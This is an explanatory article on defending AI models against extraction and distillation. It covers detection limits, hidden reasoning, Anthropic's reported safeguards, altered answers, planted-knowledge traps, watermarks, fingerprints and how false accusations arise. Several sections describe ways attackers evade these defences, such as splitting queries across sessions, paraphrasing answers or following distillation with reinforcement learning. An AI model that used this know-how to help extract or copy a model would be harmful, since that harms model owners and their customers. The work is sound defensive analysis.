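An observational defence judges clients by analysing the queries they send. It is complete if it lets honest clients use the model freely, and sound if it stops dishonest ones from extracting it. Ari Karchmer proved in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2022) that no efficient observational defence can be both complete and sound if the model is equivalent to a decision tree of moderate size.

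The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is as hard as cryptographers believe. The problem is to recover a secret string of bits from many clues, a fraction of which are wrong. Each clue gives only whether the sum of some of the bits is odd or even. Under this assumption, an attacker can use such a secret to disguise informative queries as random ones. The defender can't efficiently distinguish them from honest queries, but the attacker can use the secret to decode the answers and reconstruct the model. Any efficient rule that reliably stops this attacker must therefore also stop honest clients.

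Karchmer's theorem doesn't cover an owner who, besides examining queries, checks payment cards, links accounts or changes the model's answers. It assumes that the features of an honest query are statistically independent, which isn't true of the words in a sentence, and it concerns decision trees rather than large language models. The attack is efficient only in the mathematical sense that the work it requires grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger, so it could still need more queries than a thief can afford. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a vendor who promises perfect detection from queries alone, but it doesn't show that detectors will miss most real thieves.

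### Hidden reasoning and Anthropic's results

Since detection will miss some thieves, an owner can also try to make the model's answers less useful for training, most commonly by hiding its reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, describes a test in which Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

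Javaheri and colleagues argue that tests like this make a defence look stronger than it is, because they stop when distillation ends. A serious attacker would probably continue with reinforcement learning. In their experiments with small models, students trained on reasoning reconstructed from summaries then improved about as much as students trained on the full reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) also warns against assuming that summaries alone remove the risk. A provider should still hide the full reasoning because this raises the attacker's costs, although honest customers will then find it harder to check how the model reached an answer.

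In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that early evidence showed a fall of around 90% to 99% in the data that distillers were harvesting. According to 许, the company had combined several measures:

- Older models can no longer read newer models' reasoning, and only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced for it.
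- A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, such as requests to translate it into another language. Its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%.
- Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September they have had to pay for blocked requests.
- Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them within two hours of starting an attack.

The percentages are based on the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, which is now 10 to 100 times lower, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so if some distillers have found methods that its classifier misses, the fall would look larger than it is. The count also leaves out finished answers and code, which remain useful for training.

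A large percentage drop can still leave a lot of data. Even 1% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment with R1.

Distillers can also move to another provider. Suppose they used to take 100 units of reasoning from Claude and now take 5, plus 60 from a competitor's model. Anthropic would report a 95% fall, although the distillers' total dropped by only 35%. Anthropic warns that attackers may switch to less protected models and urges other companies to adopt similar defences. The announcement is good evidence that extracting Claude's reasoning has become harder, but weak evidence that distillers now have much less to train on.

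The defences also burden honest customers. If the classifier's false-alarm rate applies to each request and is close to 0.1%, a developer whose coding agent sends 200 requests a day would have one wrongly blocked about every five days, and would pay for that request. Some developers have also had to update their software. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away, so a provider that cares mainly about sales has a reason to do less to stop them.

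### Altered answers for suspected thieves

An owner can also change the model's answers so that people can still use them but a student model learns less from them. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) does this by changing the style of the reasoning. In one version, the model discusses an unrelated subject, such as cooking or ancient history, before solving the problem. A student model trained on these answers would learn to digress too.

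The October benchmark tested three earlier methods of altering answers. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter students on 1,000 answers from a 72-billion-parameter model. The table shows how much each method changed the students' average accuracy, in percentage points.

| How the attacker trained the student | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on answers to a fixed pool of questions | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
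| On answers to generated questions | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| On comparisons between the teacher's answers and the student's own | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Only one of the nine results is a loss of more than about one point, and two students improved. *DistillGuard* (2026) also concludes that current defences of this kind fail, although it tested only one teacher and one student, both from the same model family. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) adds that a defence can work against one kind of attacker and fail against another, so a claim of protection is likely to be overstated if it doesn't specify the kind of attacker.

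Stronger alterations make the teacher's own answers less accurate. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at strengths that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions did almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers. Even a 10% drop in accuracy would probably be too much for a commercial service.

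Altering answers only for suspected thieves would spare most customers, but it would be especially unfair to those the detector flags by mistake. They may rely on the worse answers without knowing it, whereas a failed request would let them complain or use another service. Because a detector flags many honest customers for each thief, a provider should not secretly give worse answers on suspicion alone.

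### Planted knowledge

Planting useless but true information is less harmful. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) designed a trap for attackers whose software picks terms from each answer and asks about them next. For each subject area, they prepared 1,500 questions and answers on obsolete or marginal topics, such as the medieval theory of bodily humours, and linked each to three others. When a session looks suspicious, the model adds a sentence about one of these topics to its normal answer. The attacker's software asks about that topic, gets an answer that mentions more of them, and uses up its queries on material that won't improve the student.

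In one medical test, 90.5% of the attacker's first 200 queries went to planted topics. With 500 queries, the trap lowered the student's average agreement with the target, GPT-4.1, from 44.0% to 37.8% across five medical, financial and legal tests. The detector flagged none of 8,242 honest queries.

That last figure calls for some caution because the queries were exam-style questions tested one at a time, while the suspicion score rises as a session continues. For heavy but legitimate users, Dai and Dong report that 95% of scores were no higher than 0.57, just below the alarm threshold of 0.6, but this doesn't show whether the highest 5% crossed it. A false alarm would do little harm, since the customer would still get the normal answer with an irrelevant sentence at the end.

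The trap is easy to avoid. An attacker who splits 500 queries over 20 sessions sends 25 in each, and the trap did not activate until the 22nd query. Splitting the queries reduced the trap's effect on the main medical test from about 8 percentage points to 1.1, which is within the margin of error. The trap also has little effect on attackers who prepare their questions in advance, and its 1,500 planted topics would occupy only a small part of a campaign that sends millions of queries. Planted knowledge suits a small specialist service, such as a medical chatbot, better than a general model that many companies want to copy.

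### Watermarks that a student inherits

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the owner hides in a model's answers. In a common design, a secret key marks a quarter of the vocabulary as "green" before each token, choosing a different quarter each time, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but a student trained on enough of this text may acquire the same preference. To test a suspect, the owner has it write n tokens and counts the green ones, g. If γ is the green share of the vocabulary, an innocent model should produce about γn of them, and

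z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

measures how far the count is from that expectation, in standard deviations.

Suppose a suspect model generates 10,000 tokens, of which 2,650 are green. An innocent model would produce about 2,500, with a standard deviation of 43.3, so z is 3.46. An innocent model would score this high by chance about once in 3,800 tests, a probability called the p-value. The same share of green tokens in a sample of 1,000 would give a z of 1.1, which an innocent model would exceed about one time in seven.

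Further training on unmarked text weakens the preference, and enough of it can make the pattern disappear. If the green share falls from 26.5% to 25.3%, the excess over 25% is a fifth of what it was, and the owner needs 25 times as many tokens, or 250,000, for the same confidence.

An attacker can also rewrite the answers before training on them, but this makes the student model less accurate. In the October benchmark, translating answers into French and back reduced one student's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%, while paraphrasing reduced accuracy by about two points.

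The benchmark also shows that a watermark test can detect a mark that isn't there. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested a method called Radioactivity on three pairs of students. In each pair, one student learned from marked answers and the other from unmarked ones, so the test should give a small p-value only for the first.

| How the attacker trained the student | p-value after unmarked answers | p-value after marked answers |
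|---|---|---|
| Directly on answers to a fixed pool of questions | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| On answers to generated questions | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| On comparisons between the teacher's answers and the student's own | 0.028 | 0.177 |

The student that never saw the mark got almost the same result as the second row, where a p-value of about one in 40 million would look like overwhelming proof on its own. Something else about the unmarked student's writing must therefore have skewed the test. An owner should also run the test on comparable models trained without marked text, and treat the p-value as evidence only if the test does not flag those models.

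Two other watermarks in the benchmark also gave little reliable evidence, but 1,000 answers is far fewer than a real campaign would collect. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, who developed the Radioactivity method in 2024, reported p-values below 0.00001 when only 5% of the training text was watermarked and the tester had the suspect model's weights. A watermark may therefore work better against a large campaign than it did in the benchmark.

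Watermarks can also make a model less useful. In Dai and Dong's comparison, an older method reduced accuracy for honest users by 4.8%. For providers that can't adjust token probabilities without slowing their service, *Asking Back* (2026) instead places the mark in how the model interacts with users. One of its measures is how often answers end in a question. Another developer's model could more easily have such a habit without copying, so this kind of mark needs especially careful comparison with independently developed models.

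### Fingerprints and shared training data

A planted fingerprint is better suited to identifying a stolen weights file. The owner trains the model to give fixed replies to a few secret prompts that no customer would send. If there are ten such prompts and the owner chose each reply at random from 1,000 words, an unrelated model would give three or more correct replies about once in eight million tests. A copy of the weights contains the fingerprint, but a student model trained on the original's ordinary answers probably doesn't, because the attacker never sent the secret prompts.

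Retraining a stolen model can erase its fingerprint or weaken its watermark, though light retraining may leave the fingerprint intact. The owner should plant several fingerprints and keep some in reserve, because each test reveals one of the secret prompts to whoever runs the suspected copy.

The owner can also test whether a suspect model learned from the same private training data, using the same principle as membership inference but combining many records. For example, the owner could pair 400 records from the training set with 400 similar ones that were never in it, and check which record in each pair the model predicts better. A model that did not learn from the data should predict the training record better in about 200 pairs, with a standard deviation of 10. If the suspect model does so in 236 pairs, that is 3.6 standard deviations above the expected number, and a result at least that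 high would happen by chance about once in 6,300 tests.

This works only if the two groups differ only in whether they were used in training. If the training records are older, for instance, an independent model trained on older text would be mistaken for a copy. The data must also be private, since a competitor may have trained lawfully on any public record.

### How false accusations arise

Testing many suspect models eventually produces a match by chance. If the watermark owner in the earlier example tested 1,000 innocent models, there would be a 23% chance that at least one scored 3.46 or higher. The owner should therefore demand much stronger evidence when screening many models than when testing one already suspected for other reasons.

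Models can also resemble each other because they share a common origin. The October benchmark tested DuFFin, which measures how often a suspect model gives the same answers as the original to multiple-choice questions. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the original, the benchmark compared three student models trained on its answers with four models that were not extracted from it.

| Model | Agreement with the original |
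|---|---|
| Three extracted students | 25.2%, 25.4%, 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the students' starting point | 27.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.5% |

A smaller model from the same developer and generation as the original scored highest, and two of the students agreed with the original less than their own starting model did. A randomly chosen student scored higher than a randomly chosen comparison model only 16.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An owner relying on this test would be more likely to accuse a comparison model than an actual copy.

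Even a genuine watermark match doesn't prove misconduct. People post chatbots' answers on the web, and a developer who collects web pages may train on watermarked text without opening an account with the chatbot's provider.

The accuser may be dishonest as well. In *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution* (2024), Jian Liu and colleagues showed that an accuser can search for specially altered inputs that make an independent model look stolen. One safeguard is to have owners deposit their secret prompts or keys with a neutral party before any dispute, and have that party run the test on the suspect model and several independent models.

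Account records can connect a model's answers to whoever collected them, which the statistical tests cannot do. Anthropic attributed one campaign to MiniMax partly by comparing the campaign's timing with the company's public product plans. A strong case would combine such records with a test showing that the suspect model learned from the answers.

### Responding to an extraction campaign or a theft

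The provider can revoke a thief's keys and close the accounts within minutes. It should save the request logs first, because they may be the only evidence of who collected what. It also needs to look for linked accounts, since the operator of a large network can replace closed ones quickly. Warning other providers makes it harder for the operator to move the campaign elsewhere.

It is sometimes better to watch a suspected attacker before acting. Anthropic gathered useful evidence by following MiniMax's campaign from data collection to the launch of the new model, but each extra day of watching gives the attacker more answers. At the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, two hours would yield about 250,000 exchanges. Slowing suspicious accounts during the investigation is a reasonable compromise, and it does less harm than a ban if the customer turns out to be honest.

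If someone has stolen the model's file, the owner should close the route they used, replace every password and key they could have reached, and find out which version they took. Changing the decryption key protects future copies, but the old key still opens the stolen file. If the thief has only the encrypted file, the owner should above all keep the old key out of reach and destroy it once no system needs it.

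Once readable weights have left the owner's systems, nobody can revoke them. The owner can ask websites to remove public copies and ask a court to order a known holder to delete theirs, but neither step removes private copies. The owner can still strengthen the hosted service's separate checks on requests and answers, and warn customers, such as banks, whose own defences depend on the stolen model.
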